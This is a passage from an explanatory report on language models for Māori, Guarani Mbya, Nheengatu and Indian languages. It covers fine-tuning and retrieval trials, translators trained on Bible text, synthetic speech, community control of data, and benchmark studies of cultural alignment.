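After these results the team stopped training chat models and tried retrieval. It gave unmodified models a Māori text on sailing double-hulled canoes, and later an article on Māori education, and told them to answer only from the text and only in Māori. An earlier trial with an English document had gone well, but with the Māori texts most models repeated the question, replied that they did not know or wrote nonsense. When asked what a *korowai* (a cloak) is for, Llama-3.1 8B answered *tiakareti*, which means chocolate. The team had hoped for an answer saying that the cloak keeps a person warm and shows prestige.

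Part of the trouble arose during retrieval, before the chat model received any text. The retrieval software turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The team used a standard English-centred embedding model whose vocabulary does not seem to cover Māori, so the software may have selected the wrong passages. One of the team's main recommendations is to build a Māori embedding model, which would cost far less to make than a chat model.

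Several models also wrote *ngä* for *ngā*, which puzzled the team. The error appeared with the education article but not the canoe text, so it probably came from the article's file. Older Māori fonts often stored macrons as umlauts.

Only NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral and NVIDIA, gave answers that the team called reasonable, and even that description is generous. Of the three answers in the report, the one on why doctors should meet Māori patients contains the expected point about better health, but the one on why teachers once taught in the dark makes no sense. The report's summary gives NeMo 82% accuracy and Whisper, the OpenAI speech recogniser that Te Hiku's staff had criticised, 96%, but the report describes no test that could have produced either figure. The 96% resembles Whisper's own estimate of how likely one recording was to be in Māori. Whisper did transcribe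 Māori well enough that the team saw no need to fine-tune it.

### What translated instructions carry besides language

A translated instruction keeps the original's choice of subject, imagined reader and idea of a good answer. The Waikato team trained a small classifier that could distinguish its translated Alpaca from text written in Māori about 98% of the time. One translated example is a request for an algorithm that checks whether an input object is valid. An authentic one is a message of love and greetings to the landing places of the fish and to the canoe that hauled it up, meaning the North and South Islands in the story of how Māui fished up the land. The classifier may have learnt to detect computing topics as much as bad Māori. A model fine-tuned on the translated Alpaca learns from the same topics that people who speak Māori to it mostly want help with subjects like algorithms.

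Alpaca also pairs each request with a single finished answer. In 1News' *'What is real?'* (2025), Keegan objects to giving only one answer, and calls the Māori that existing AI tools produce "colonised". His example is the Māori new year, which some iwi date from the rising of Matariki (the Pleiades) and others from that of Puanga (Rigel). Māori are comfortable with both, but he expects ChatGPT to pick one. A model trained on translated question-and-answer pairs is unlikely to learn to say that the answer depends on where the person's family comes from, or that some requests, perhaps including one for a karakia, should go to an elder.

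A few of the Waikato models' outputs describe Māori as an outsider would. The fine-tuned Gemma called them "a race of people exclusively confined to the land of New Zealand". Llama-2 described Ranginui, the sky father, as a giant with a long beard and flowing hair, which sounds more like Zeus. In a Māori recording that the team used to test transcription, Ranginui is an ancestor who stands here above us, and Papatūānuku, the earth, lies below. Llama-2 gave its description in English, so it probably came from the base model and not from the translated data. The team did not test any model's values, and most of the outputs are too garbled to reveal any. The case against translated instructions therefore rests mostly on how fine-tuning works. A model learns to imitate the answers it is given, including their assumptions.

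### What open models can do now

Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft took a similar plan much further in *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"). They continued pretraining Google's Gemma-3 on 745 million tokens, split roughly equally between Māori web text, English educational text translated into Māori, and English. After fine-tuning, they merged the result with Google's own chat version, much as Cheng and colleagues did for Cantonese, but gave each part a weight. Weights of about 0.6 for the Māori training and 0.4 for Google's chat training gave the best balance between Māori and English.

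| Model | Average, all Māori tests | General knowledge (%) | Reading comprehension (%) | Translation into Māori (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 37.3 | 30.4 | 28.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 37.6 | 44.7 | 22.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.7 | 34.6 | 22.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 45.5 | 54.6 | 50.3 | 15.4 |
| BYOL Māori 4B | 48.4 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 23.0 |
| BYOL Māori 12B | 52.3 | 52.5 | 62.8 | 24.3 |

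Guessing would score 25% on the knowledge and reading tests. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Size alone evidently did not help, since GPT-OSS, by far the largest model in the table, could barely translate into Māori. The general models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer open models probably do better.

The 12B Māori model also roughly matched GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, at answering questions about Wikipedia passages, as judged by GPT-5. It has as many parameters as NeMo, which ran on one of the Waikato team's 24-gigabyte cards. It is therefore now feasible to run a Māori chat model on a local machine, which the team could not get to work in 2024. Much of the improvement seems to come from training on more text. In a trial with Chichewa, a language of Malawi, LoRA delivered about four-fifths of the gain that Zamir and colleagues got from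 training every parameter, so Waikato's use of LoRA probably held its model back less than its lack of data did.

The dilemma over control remains. Zamir and colleagues thank the Government of Nunavut for its help with Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, but mention no Māori organisation. Anyone can run the model in Hamilton, but Microsoft AI for Good Lab's *BYOL Māori 12B* puts it under Google's terms of use for Gemma, which no iwi wrote.

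The model also depends on translated and rewritten text at every stage. Another language model rewrote even the genuine Māori web text to make it clearer and better organised, which may well have removed features of dialect. Much of the fine-tuning data came from question-and-answer pairs in English, French, Dutch, Spanish and Italian. Most of the tests are machine translations of English ones, which favours a model trained on machine-translated Māori, and a high score is weak evidence of how well the model handles tikanga. Developers still have a strong incentive to work this way, since adding translated English text in the Chichewa trial raised the average score by more than two points.

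The merging step deliberately brings in norms. The Māori training had weakened Gemma's handling of toxic and biased language. On one English test of recognising toxic statements, the larger model's score fell from 86% to 60%, and merging brought it back to 86%. Few people would want the weakened version, but the merge restored Google's standard of what is offensive, and Zamir and colleagues measured it only in English. They recommend that communities help create safety data that reflect local norms.

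### A voice for one dialect

Keegan's next project was much narrower and worked much better. He and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, built a synthetic voice that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. The original plan, the University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice*, called for about 30 hours of recordings, but 7 hours and 45 minutes were enough. All the recordings are of one consenting speaker, the translator and educator Ngaringi Katipa. She first read from books, and Keegan's brother Peter, a linguist, then supplied sentences and rare words to fill the gaps.

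Eng adapted an open-source set of rules that converts letters into sounds, so the model didn't have to work out Māori pronunciation from spelling. He compares this to "a head start". Piper, which runs offline on an ordinary machine, was the best of three open-source designs he tried. IEEE Spectrum gives the voice's word error rate as 6.78%. For a synthetic voice, this normally means the share of words that a listener or a recogniser gets wrong, so it isn't comparable with Te Hiku's 10% for transcription. The team also played real and synthetic clips to 68 fluent speakers, including some of Katipa's relatives. The speakers told the two kinds of clip apart 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

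The voice could succeed with so little data because the model only has to pronounce sentences that somebody else supplies, which requires no knowledge of the world.

Google funded the work with a substantial, undisclosed sum, placing no restrictions on the money and taking no stake in the result. According to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), the offer came in an unsolicited email one Saturday night, and Keegan wondered whether it was a hoax. He was grateful but does not think Māori can count on a large foreign company to save their language. Google also has its own uses for good Māori speech. *#tereo* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that the company worked with the Māori Language Commission to improve how Google Maps pronounces place names.

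Keegan has not released the voice publicly. He says that it belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law, but that in Māori terms she is looking after it for her grandchildren. He wants guardianship to pass from the university to her three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, and was still discussing this with them in May 2026. The arrangement would resemble Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga License in spirit, but with the speaker's own iwi in charge. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, has donated a year of hosting, after which someone will have to pay for it.

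Keegan hopes eventually to have a separate language model for each iwi, starting perhaps with Maniapoto or Tūhoe. The voice is a weak precedent for this. Zamir and colleagues had to supplement the written Māori of the whole country with translations, and a single dialect has far less text, so an iwi's chat model would depend even more heavily on its base model. The prototype voice already raises this problem. According to 1News, users can speak a question to it, other systems including an AI model compose a reply in Māori, and the voice reads the reply out. The three iwi could therefore have full control of the voice but no say in the content of the replies.

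## Text models for Indigenous languages in Brazil

Models have less text to learn from in Guarani Mbya, which 6,000 to 8,000 people in Brazil speak, than in Māori, which has newspapers, theses and parliamentary debates. Guarani Mbya has a dictionary, some folk tales and schoolbooks, and a translation of the New Testament. The New Testament contains about twice as many sentences paired with a translation as everything else that researchers at IBM collected.

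IBM's Brazilian laboratory and the University of São Paulo have worked on writing tools for Indigenous languages since 2022 through the PROLIND project. They had to decide early on whether to use Bible translations, because churches have translated the New Testament into dozens of Brazilian languages that have little other translated text.

### The "monster"

In *Balancing Social Impact, Opportunities, and Ethical Constraints of Using AI*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues describe the first experiment, in which IBM further trained mBERT, a Google model that already covered about a hundred languages, on Bible translations in 51 Brazilian Indigenous languages. The resulting model correctly identified the language of a text about 95% of the time.

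The researchers then listed the ethical guidelines they had arguably broken. They had not consulted any Indigenous community or asked any people for permission to include their language. Their only text came from a religion long involved in colonisation, and they had not considered who would govern the model. They defended this by saying they wanted some evidence that the method worked before taking up a community's time. That is reasonable for a laboratory test, but it means the company has settled on a method before any speaker has a say.

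The team called the model a potential "monster" and set four conditions to contain it. Everyone on the team had to know what was wrong with it. The team would not release it, even to other researchers. They would tell communities that the model existed, and no tool tested in a community would use it without that community's express authorisation.

### A school on the edge of São Paulo

In 2023 the Guarani Mbya community of Tenondé Porã, on the outskirts of São Paulo, invited a team of researchers into its high school. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes 14 workshops over three months. The students spoke Guarani fluently but were still learning to write it, and they hardly used it online except as a private code in the game Free Fire. At the second workshop the researchers showed the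 students a translator they knew was bad, partly to make the point that experts can fail too.

The later prototypes combined a dictionary, a translator and suggestions for finishing a word or sentence. Students mostly ignored the suggestions and the translator, yet by the third workshop they were writing longer and more complex sentences. Having something to write about probably helped them more than the software did. One of the best sessions used photographs of a Guarani land-rights protest and the clash with riot police that followed.

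After four months the community asked the team to suspend the work, and the team did so. (Tanner and Kerry attribute the pause to the project's leaders, but the request came from the community.) Accounts of the reasons differ. Pinhanez and colleagues report concern about exposing the language and culture to the internet, which had reached the village at high speed only a year before. IBM Research's *Can AI help to promote endangered Indigenous languages?* mentions a debate over whether children should learn the language by traditional or digital means. The university's linguists, Finbow, Storto and colleagues (2026), write in *Processos e Produtos do Projeto "Processamento Ético de Línguas Indígenas"* that community leaders were uncomfortable with machine translation of their language. The linguists thought the leaders feared someone might hack the technology and publish religious or political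 matters that the community kept to itself.

All three accounts come from outsiders. Bruna Franchetto, a linguist who reviewed the article by Finbow and colleagues, asked whether only the leaders had felt this discomfort and what it consisted of. The other reviewer, Evandro Bonfim, pointed out that secrecy is part of how many Indigenous peoples understand language. If secrecy was the concern in Tenondé Porã, a better translator would have made the problem worse, because it would have let strangers read more.

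The team discarded the Guarani translator as a tool, but research on the language continued. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages*, a paper from November 2025, describes fine-tuning Meta's NLLB-200 on about 3,000 Guarani Mbya sentence pairs, which seem to be the ones IBM had collected earlier. Those sentences come from published books, whose author had given permission. So the community could stop a tool in its own school but had no such control over experiments with texts already in print. A village of about 1,500 people also could not easily speak for Guarani Mbya communities elsewhere in Brazil, or in Paraguay and Argentina.

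### What a translator learns from the New Testament

Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, measured the benefits and unwanted effects of training a translator on the Bible. They started with WMT19, a German-to-English translator with 315 million parameters that had apparently not been trained on Guarani. They fine-tuned it to translate Guarani Mbya into English, using different mixtures of the two kinds of text, and scored the results in BLEU, the measure that Zamir and colleagues used for Māori.

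| Fine-tuning text | Score on everyday sentences | Score on Bible verses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| New Testament (6,340 verses) | 7 | 24 |
| Dictionary, tales and schoolbooks (3,155 sentences) | 11 | 3 |
| New Testament first, then the rest | 15 | 11 |
| Everything at once | 15 | 28 |

The "everyday" test sentences came from the same dictionary, tales and schoolbooks as the training sentences, which favours the models trained on those books. Even so, adding the Bible to the training data raised the everyday score by about a third. All the scores are low. When the team graded 300 outputs of the dictionary-based translator by hand, it found 7% usable as they were and another 28% usable after correction.

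The translator trained only on the Bible turned almost everything into scripture. It translated a sentence about a man who comes home and speaks to his wife as one about a man who came to the tomb and spoke to his mother. The combined translator was much better, but Domingues and colleagues still found possible traces of the Bible in 14 of its 300 outputs (4.7%). Two mentioned Jesus, including "he killed three of the jesus", where the original had three tapirs. A question about spilling tea became one about untying the strap of a sandal.

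The true rate may be lower. One of the 14 is "small tree with adjective subordinate prayer", which the team marked because of the last word. In Portuguese, *oração* means both "prayer" and "clause", so this is almost certainly a grammatical note from the dictionary that a commercial translation service mistranslated into English. The team admits that "If I die, I die" is doubtful too. It also counted traces only for the translator trained on all the texts at once. The version trained on the Bible first and the other books afterwards did equally well on everyday sentences and much worse on verses, so it may have lost some of the biblical style. A count for that version would have been more useful to a community choosing between the two.

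Training on many languages together caused a different problem. Pinhanez and colleagues fine-tuned single models on New Testaments in 39 languages. Each English verse was then the correct output for up to 39 different sentences, and the models began to memorize verses and output them instead of translating, which inflated their scores. The team concluded that a separate translation model for each language was safer. This also avoids mixing a people's language with those of others it may have no ties to.

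### Foreign norms in the community's own language

The base model did not introduce Jesus into the translation about tapirs. Another translator used the same base model but was trained only on the dictionary and other books, and the outputs the team published from it show no sign of scripture. Switching to another base model would not help a community remove this slant, because the slant comes from the text used to teach the model the language.

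Missionary influence may also be harder to notice in Guarani text. A missionary who translates a Gospel must pick or invent local words for "sin", "spirit" and "lord", and a student who is learning to write may take those choices for ordinary Guarani. Pinhanez and colleagues add that mission translations often helped to impose a way of spelling. The experiment shows the problem only indirectly, because it translated into English. A model that wrote Guarani would draw on the missionaries' own wording, but the team did not count how often that happens.

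For these reasons the team classed the Bible data as potentially "toxic" and ruled that, in principle, no deployed system should use it without the explicit agreement of the Indigenous community. The rule covers 188,033 verses of New Testament translations, which IBM took from public Bible websites. Tanner and Kerry attribute such texts mainly to colonial priests, but Pinhanez and colleagues write that Evangelical churches made many of them in the past hundred years. The rule does not cover dictionaries, tales and schoolbooks, but the team has a separate policy of not sharing that material, or models trained on it, without permission.

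Domingues and colleagues leave the final decision to the speakers, but their advice depends on how the translator will be used. Where people urgently need one, a community could give the combined version to members who understand the risk, and monitor its output. They recommend the weaker version, trained without the Bible, for a wider public, especially non-Indigenous users who might mistake its errors for Guarani culture.

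But many speakers are Christians and may regard the translated Bible as their own. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that it is sacred to some Indigenous people, which is why they write "culturally toxic" instead of "toxic". The Native writers they quote against it are a Dakota and a Californian, and neither can speak for a Guarani congregation. A believer could fairly object to a company's researchers calling the book she reads every Sunday "culturally toxic". The rule lets a community agree to the use of the text, but it doesn't cover disagreements between Christians and non-Christians in the same village.

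The line between missionary and native text is even less clear in Nheengatu, the project's second language. According to *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), Jesuit missions carried it up the Amazon as the language of catechism. It later replaced the original language of the Baré people and became a mark of being Baré. Leaving out the Bible therefore does not remove all missionary influence from Nheengatu text.

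São Paulo students are also building translators for Old Tupi, an extinct relative that presents an even harder case. Finbow and colleagues note that the only surviving colonial texts by native writers are letters from one family. Jesuits wrote most of the rest, including a catechism from 1618 that the students plan to annotate. The linguists see no problem with the origin of these sources, because the texts are in the public domain and the language has no native speakers. But three peoples are now reviving Old Tupi, and if IBM's reasoning about New Testaments also applies to a colonial catechism, using it should require their agreement.

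### Nheengatu on the Rio Negro

Pesquisa FAPESP reports that between 6,000 and 30,000 people speak Nheengatu. To train the translator in its Nheengatu writing assistant, IBM gathered about 7,000 sentence pairs from a lexicon, textbooks and stories, and used no Bible text. In the first version, 18% of the test outputs were usable without changes. Because the data set was so small, a few blank or garbled entries were enough to make the model produce blank or garbled output. The team then checked the whole data set by hand, removed 6% of the entries and fixed errors in about 10%. After retraining the model, the team graded 48% of the outputs near perfect and another 17% correct or mostly correct.

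The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the team cleaned the test sentences as well. The average BLEU score rose from 18.9 to 38.6, with a standard deviation of 47.1. If the standard deviation is right, nearly every output either matched the expected sentence almost word for word or had almost nothing in common with it. The team had treated a wide spread of scores as a sign of memorisation in its Bible models, so some test sentences may have had close copies in the training data.

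The team had also changed how it worked with communities. Developers usually collect data first and look for users later. Pinhanez and colleagues propose to start, with the community's approval, with a rough model built from published dictionaries, and then decide what to improve based on how people use it. The community would own any new data and control the trained model, while the training code could be open to all.

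They tried this with two Baré villages, Juruti and Tabocal dos Pereira, about five hours by boat from the town of São Gabriel da Cachoeira. A regional assembly approved the idea in April 2024, and in May 2025 the university signed an agreement with FOIRN, the federation of Indigenous organisations of the Rio Negro. Until the 1970s, one of the villages sent children to mission schools. Former pupils told Finbow and colleagues that teachers there often punished them for speaking their own language. Students now speak Nheengatu among themselves but never use it online.

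In July 2025 the team installed a classroom with 20 tablets, a satellite link and a solar panel in each village. An anonymous donor paid for the classrooms, which cost about $8,500 each according to the project's website, Yẽgatu Digital. Weekly workshops for about 110 students began in August. *Designing a writing assistant for the Nheengatu Language* (Pinhanez, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes how two local teachers had meanwhile been correcting the software's dictionary, aligning its spelling with local use and marking words unsuitable for school. Their role was limited, but it let people from the villages decide what counts as a correct word.

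The team planned a final evaluation for December 2025. In a June 2026 article, Finbow and colleagues call the partnership a success and cite strong support in both villages, but give no figures for how much Nheengatu the students write. A parallel effort with Nheengatu-speaking university students in Campinas ended in 2024 because the students had too little time. Guarani Nhandewa, the most endangered language, has three speakers left, all over 60, in the two coastal villages where the linguists work. The project uses games and fortnightly lessons there, and no AI.

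### IBM's part in it

Pinhanez and colleagues write that it would be naive to think AI can save a language, because communities revive languages themselves and many are at risk of losing their land. They say the project will have succeeded when nobody needs the researchers any more. On the first day at the Guarani school, a student asked when the team would start teaching computer science.

For now the villages need IBM, because the translators run as an online service that IBM developed, presumably on computers that no village controls. Finbow and colleagues do state that the tools belong to the speakers, who will decide on access. Tanner and Kerry think the fear that a company will keep the benefits is valid, but they also warn that keeping a language entirely offline deprives its speakers of useful tools. IBM can answer that it collected no data from the communities, but it is still unclear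 who would benefit if the methods became a product.

*The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, from October 2026, criticizes the earlier published results for translation between Portuguese and Nheengatu as "closed industrial research". IBM withholds its data and models to protect the speakers, but this also prevents outsiders, including Nheengatu speakers with the necessary skills, from checking the results or building on them.

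The new project offers an open translation system and a documented method for rebuilding its data. Its main text is Brazil's constitution, which 15 Indigenous people spent two years translating into Nheengatu. A model trained on it will presumably tend towards legal and official language, much as the models in IBM's experiments tended towards the language of the Gospels, although here Indigenous translators chose the Nheengatu wording.

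## Whether Indian language models reflect Indian values

None of the Māori or Brazilian projects measured whether a model's values match those of the people it serves. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) did this for India. The researchers gave six models built for Indian languages and six general models two tests of values and two of practices. They also had Indians write short essays with suggestions from one model of each kind. They conclude that the Indian models match Indian norms no better than the general ones, and sometimes worse than the base model they were built from.

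The Indian models are regional, built for a very large country, and no minority controls any of them. The results still matter for smaller groups because several of the developers worked much as a small group would have to, fine-tuning a foreign base model largely on instructions machine-translated from English. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and far more text than Māori or Guarani Mbya. If this method doesn't bring Indian norms into a Hindi model, a people with a few thousand written sentences has little reason to expect more from it.

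The Indian models are Airavata and Gajendra (7 billion parameters each), Aryabhatta (8 billion), Nanda (10 billion), Krutrim-2 (12 billion) and Sarvam-M (24 billion). Of the general models, Mistral 3.1, Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma and Aya are similar in size to the Indian ones, and GPT-4o is a stronger model included as a reference. Airavata and Gajendra were built from Llama-2, Aryabhatta from Gemma and Sarvam-M from Mistral 3.1, which gives four pairs of models before and after Indian training.

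### The values map

The first test of values uses a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. Every five years, interviewers ask people in about 120 countries hundreds of questions. *PLURAL* (2026) reports 156,658 respondents in the data from the latest round, including those from a European sister survey. The map uses only ten of the questions. Eight cover how happy people are, whether they trust others, how important God is to them, how proud they are of their nationality, whether they have signed a petition, whether more respect for authority would be good, and whether homosexuality and abortion are ever justifiable. The other two cover national priorities and the qualities that children should learn at home.

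Principal component analysis, a statistical method, reduces each country's ten average answers to two numbers. It finds the weighted sum of the answers on which countries differ most, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. One of the resulting axes runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which put personal freedom and participation first. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart's finding that the two axes explain 71% of the variation between societies. Researchers can run a language model's answers to the same ten questions through the same calculation and plot the model among the countries.

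Agarwal and colleagues asked each question 100 times, ten times with each of ten wordings of the instruction. India lies in the corner of the map for traditional and survival values, and no model landed there under any kind of prompt. With the default English prompt, every Indian model was further from India than the United States is. On this basis, the paper claims that an American is a closer proxy for Indian values than any Indian model. Sarvam-M was the closest to India of the six Indian models, but its base model, Mistral 3.1, was closer.

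### Ninety-four questions of opinion

The second test of values uses surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which record what share of people in each country chose each answer. Agarwal and colleagues picked 94 questions on which Indians and Americans clearly differ. They measured the probability that a model assigned to each option, rather than having it write an answer, and averaged this over different orders of the options because some models are biased towards whichever comes first. They left out GPT-4o because it doesn't expose these probabilities.

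They then calculated how similar the model's percentages were to those of each country. Similarity here is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of percentages are. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. The *cultural alignment differential*, or CAD, compares the two similarities:

CAD = similarity to Indian answers − similarity to American answers

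A positive CAD means that the model leans towards India, and a negative one that it leans towards the United States. If the two countries nearly agree on a question, a model has little room to lean either way. The *normalised* version therefore divides by the distance between the countries:

nCAD = CAD / (1 − similarity between Indian and American answers)

Suppose a model's answers to a question have a similarity of 0.50 to the Indian answers and 0.62 to the American ones, and the Indian and American answers have a similarity of 0.45 to each other. The CAD is 0.50 − 0.62 = −0.12. The distance between the two countries' answers is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so the nCAD is −0.12 / 0.55, or about −0.22. The model leans towards the American answers by about 22% of the largest lean possible on that question.

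These numbers are invented, but Sarvam-M's average over the real questions was also about −0.22, slightly more American than its base model's. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned significantly towards the United States. Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra were close to zero, and no model leaned significantly towards India. Agarwal and colleagues count neutrality as a failure in a model made for one country, which is fair when its developers advertise it as culturally aware, as Nanda's do.

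One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% of respondents called it somewhat or very good, compared with 17% in the United States. Sarvam-M assigned 98% probability to "very bad", and Llama-3.1 assigned it 99%. On how much of a danger Iran's government poses, Sarvam-M divided its probability almost evenly between "great" and "moderate", while most Indian respondents chose "small" or "none".

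The question about military rule also shows a difficulty with using opinion polls as the target. Many Indians who want a model to respect their customs would not want it to recommend a coup, regardless of poll results. A low score is evidence that a model doesn't reflect what Indians currently think, but a community would have to decide separately, for each question, whether it should.

### Before and after Indian training

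The tests of practices have right answers. Agarwal and colleagues used 46 multiple-choice questions about India and 20 about the United States from CulturalBench, whose questions were checked by people from each culture. One question is which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. For etiquette they used NormAd, which has 29 Indian scenes. The model reads each scene and judges whether the behaviour was acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "neither". In one scene, a guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful.

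| Base model → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion | Knowledge of India (%) | Knowledge of the US (%) | Indian etiquette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 | 36 → 37 |
| Llama-2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 | 36 → 36 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 | 48 → 38 |
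| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 | 61 → 35 |

Guessing would score 25% on knowledge and 33% on etiquette. The etiquette column covers questions that name only the country, so the model has to work out the custom.

The opinion figures contradict the claim about Americans. On these 94 questions, the average similarity between Indian and American answers is 0.48. Four of the six Indian models are closer than that to Indian opinion, scoring from 0.54 to 0.61, while Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2 (0.35) score lower. In all four pairs of an Indian model and its base model, the Indian model was closer to Indian opinion.

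Similarity to American opinion also rose in every pair, which makes this less of a success. The most likely explanation is that the models became less certain. Real populations are divided, so a model that puts 99% on one answer resembles none of them. On the question about military rule, a model that gave each of the five recorded responses a 20% chance would have a similarity of well over 0.8 to the Indian answers and about 0.6 at most to the American ones, without favouring any answer. Gajendra and Airavata may have neutral scores for a similar reason, since they also did little better than chance on etiquette.

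All twelve models scored higher on knowledge for the United States than for India. That comparison is weak because the questions differ and the American ones may be easier. Comparing the two models within each pair gives better evidence, since both answered the same questions. Indian training lowered the score for India in three pairs and raised it by three points in the fourth.

Some of these changes are tiny. Sarvam-M's fall from 81% to 79% amounts to about one question in 46. Agarwal and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but they asked each question 120 times and seem to have counted every repetition as separate evidence. Gajendra's fall from 57% to 45% amounts to five or six questions. It also lost ten points on the American questions, so it probably became a worse model in general. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the Indian developers, because they often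 started from the plain version of a base model, while Agarwal and colleagues compared their models with the version that its original maker had already trained to follow instructions.

Sarvam-M's result on etiquette is harder to explain away. It scored 35% on Indian scenes, down from 61% for its base model, Mistral 3.1, a loss of seven or eight scenes out of 29. On American scenes the score rose from 56% to 60%. Mistral 3.1 answered correctly that Emily should not have used her left hand, while Sarvam-M consistently called it acceptable. Part of the loss was a general decline in applying rules, since even when the question spelled out the rule, Sarvam-M scored 14 points below Mistral 3.1 on Indian scenes and 11 points below it on American ones. But a general decline doesn't explain a 26-point fall on Indian scenes alongside a small gain on American ones. When the question named only the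 country, Mistral 3.1 was also the only one of the twelve models to do better on Indian scenes than on American ones, an advantage that Indian training removed.

### What a prompt can do

*Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) summarises an earlier study that placed GPT models on the values map. Telling the later models which nationality to adopt moved them closer to that country's actual position in 71% to 81% of cases, though a substantial gap remained.

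Agarwal and colleagues prompted the models with "You are an average person in India", and also translated the questions into Hindi. On the map, the nationality prompt moved the general models about 20% closer to India and the Indian models only 6% closer. Hindi questions moved the Indian models 18% closer, mainly because those models shifted towards the United States, which lies in roughly the same direction as India. On the opinion questions, none of the prompts changed the Indian models' average nCAD by more than 0.06. With prompts entirely in Hindi, Aryabhatta and Gajendra leaned significantly towards India, but only by 7% and 4% of the possible maximum.

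Asking in Hindi had a much larger effect on knowledge scores, mostly lowering them. GPT-4o's score on India dropped from 85% to 64%, and Sarvam-M's from 79% to 55%. A Hindi speaker who asks Sarvam-M about Indian customs is therefore more likely to get a right answer by asking in English. GPT-4o had translated the questions, and poor translations may account for part of the drop.

The same figures include the results most favorable to the Indian developers, which the paper doesn't discuss. On Hindi questions about India, Airavata scored 39% against its base model's 27%, and Aryabhatta scored 49% against 40%. Gajendra was two points ahead of its base model and Sarvam-M three points behind. This comparison is more relevant to the people these models serve than the English one. But in every pair except Gajendra's, the Indian model did better relative to its base model on Hindi questions about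 America than on Hindi questions about India. Airavata, for example, scored 48% on the American questions and its base model 32%. The training seems to have improved the models' Hindi, which helped them use what they had already learned about either country, but it doesn't seem to have taught them much about India.

### Essays with an Indian assistant

For the writing study, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 115 Indians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. Twenty-four people wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions for completing their sentences, which they could accept or ignore. The suggestions came from GPT-4o for 36 people, from Sarvam-M for 29, and from Sarvam-M with an added instruction that the user was Indian for 26.

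When people started writing about a food or a public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. It suggested pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and Malala Yousafzai, much as GPT-4o did. For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, which is an American Independence Day custom.

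Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions still read like a travel brochure. Festivals were "vibrant and joyful" and food had "spices that tell a story". Other suggestions explained words that an Indian reader knows, as in "naan bread". The researchers judged these phrases themselves and did not compare them with how often Indians write that way unaided, so this evidence is weaker than the count of foods and celebrities.

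They also used embeddings to measure how close the assisted essays were to the unaided ones. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with Sarvam-M and the added instruction. Essays written with the Indian model were slightly closer to the unaided ones, but few readers would notice the difference.

The study compares Sarvam-M with GPT-4o but not with its base model, Mistral 3.1, so it can't show whether Indian training changed the suggestions. It does show that the training didn't prevent suggestions such as pizza for an Indian user. Multiple-choice tests miss this problem, because a model can correctly identify which god takes the form of a monkey and still make such a suggestion. Adding one line to the prompt corrected the choice of food, and a small community could easily do the same. Improving how the food was described would require someone to write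 better examples.

### How much of the measurement is noise

All the map results depend on a model giving roughly the same answer each time. Nguyen and Ahmad (August 2026) tested this in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* by asking twelve models the ten map questions in English. The models came from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, and none was Indian.

They measured three kinds of variation for each question. The first, σ(seed), is how much a model's answers vary when it gets the identical prompt ten times. The second, σ(prompt), is how much they vary over 30 versions of the instruction, with ten descriptions of the respondent ("an average person", "a typical individual") in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The third, σ(culture), is how much the average answers of the twelve models differ from one another. Each σ is a standard deviation.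 The noise-to-signal ratio is

NSR = (σ(seed) + σ(prompt)) / σ(culture)

On the question of how important God is, answered on a scale of 1 to 10, Gemma 2's answers varied by 1.62 between runs and by 1.52 between prompts. The models' averages varied by 1.90. The noise in Gemma 2's answers was therefore larger than the typical difference between models, by a ratio of (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90 = 1.65.

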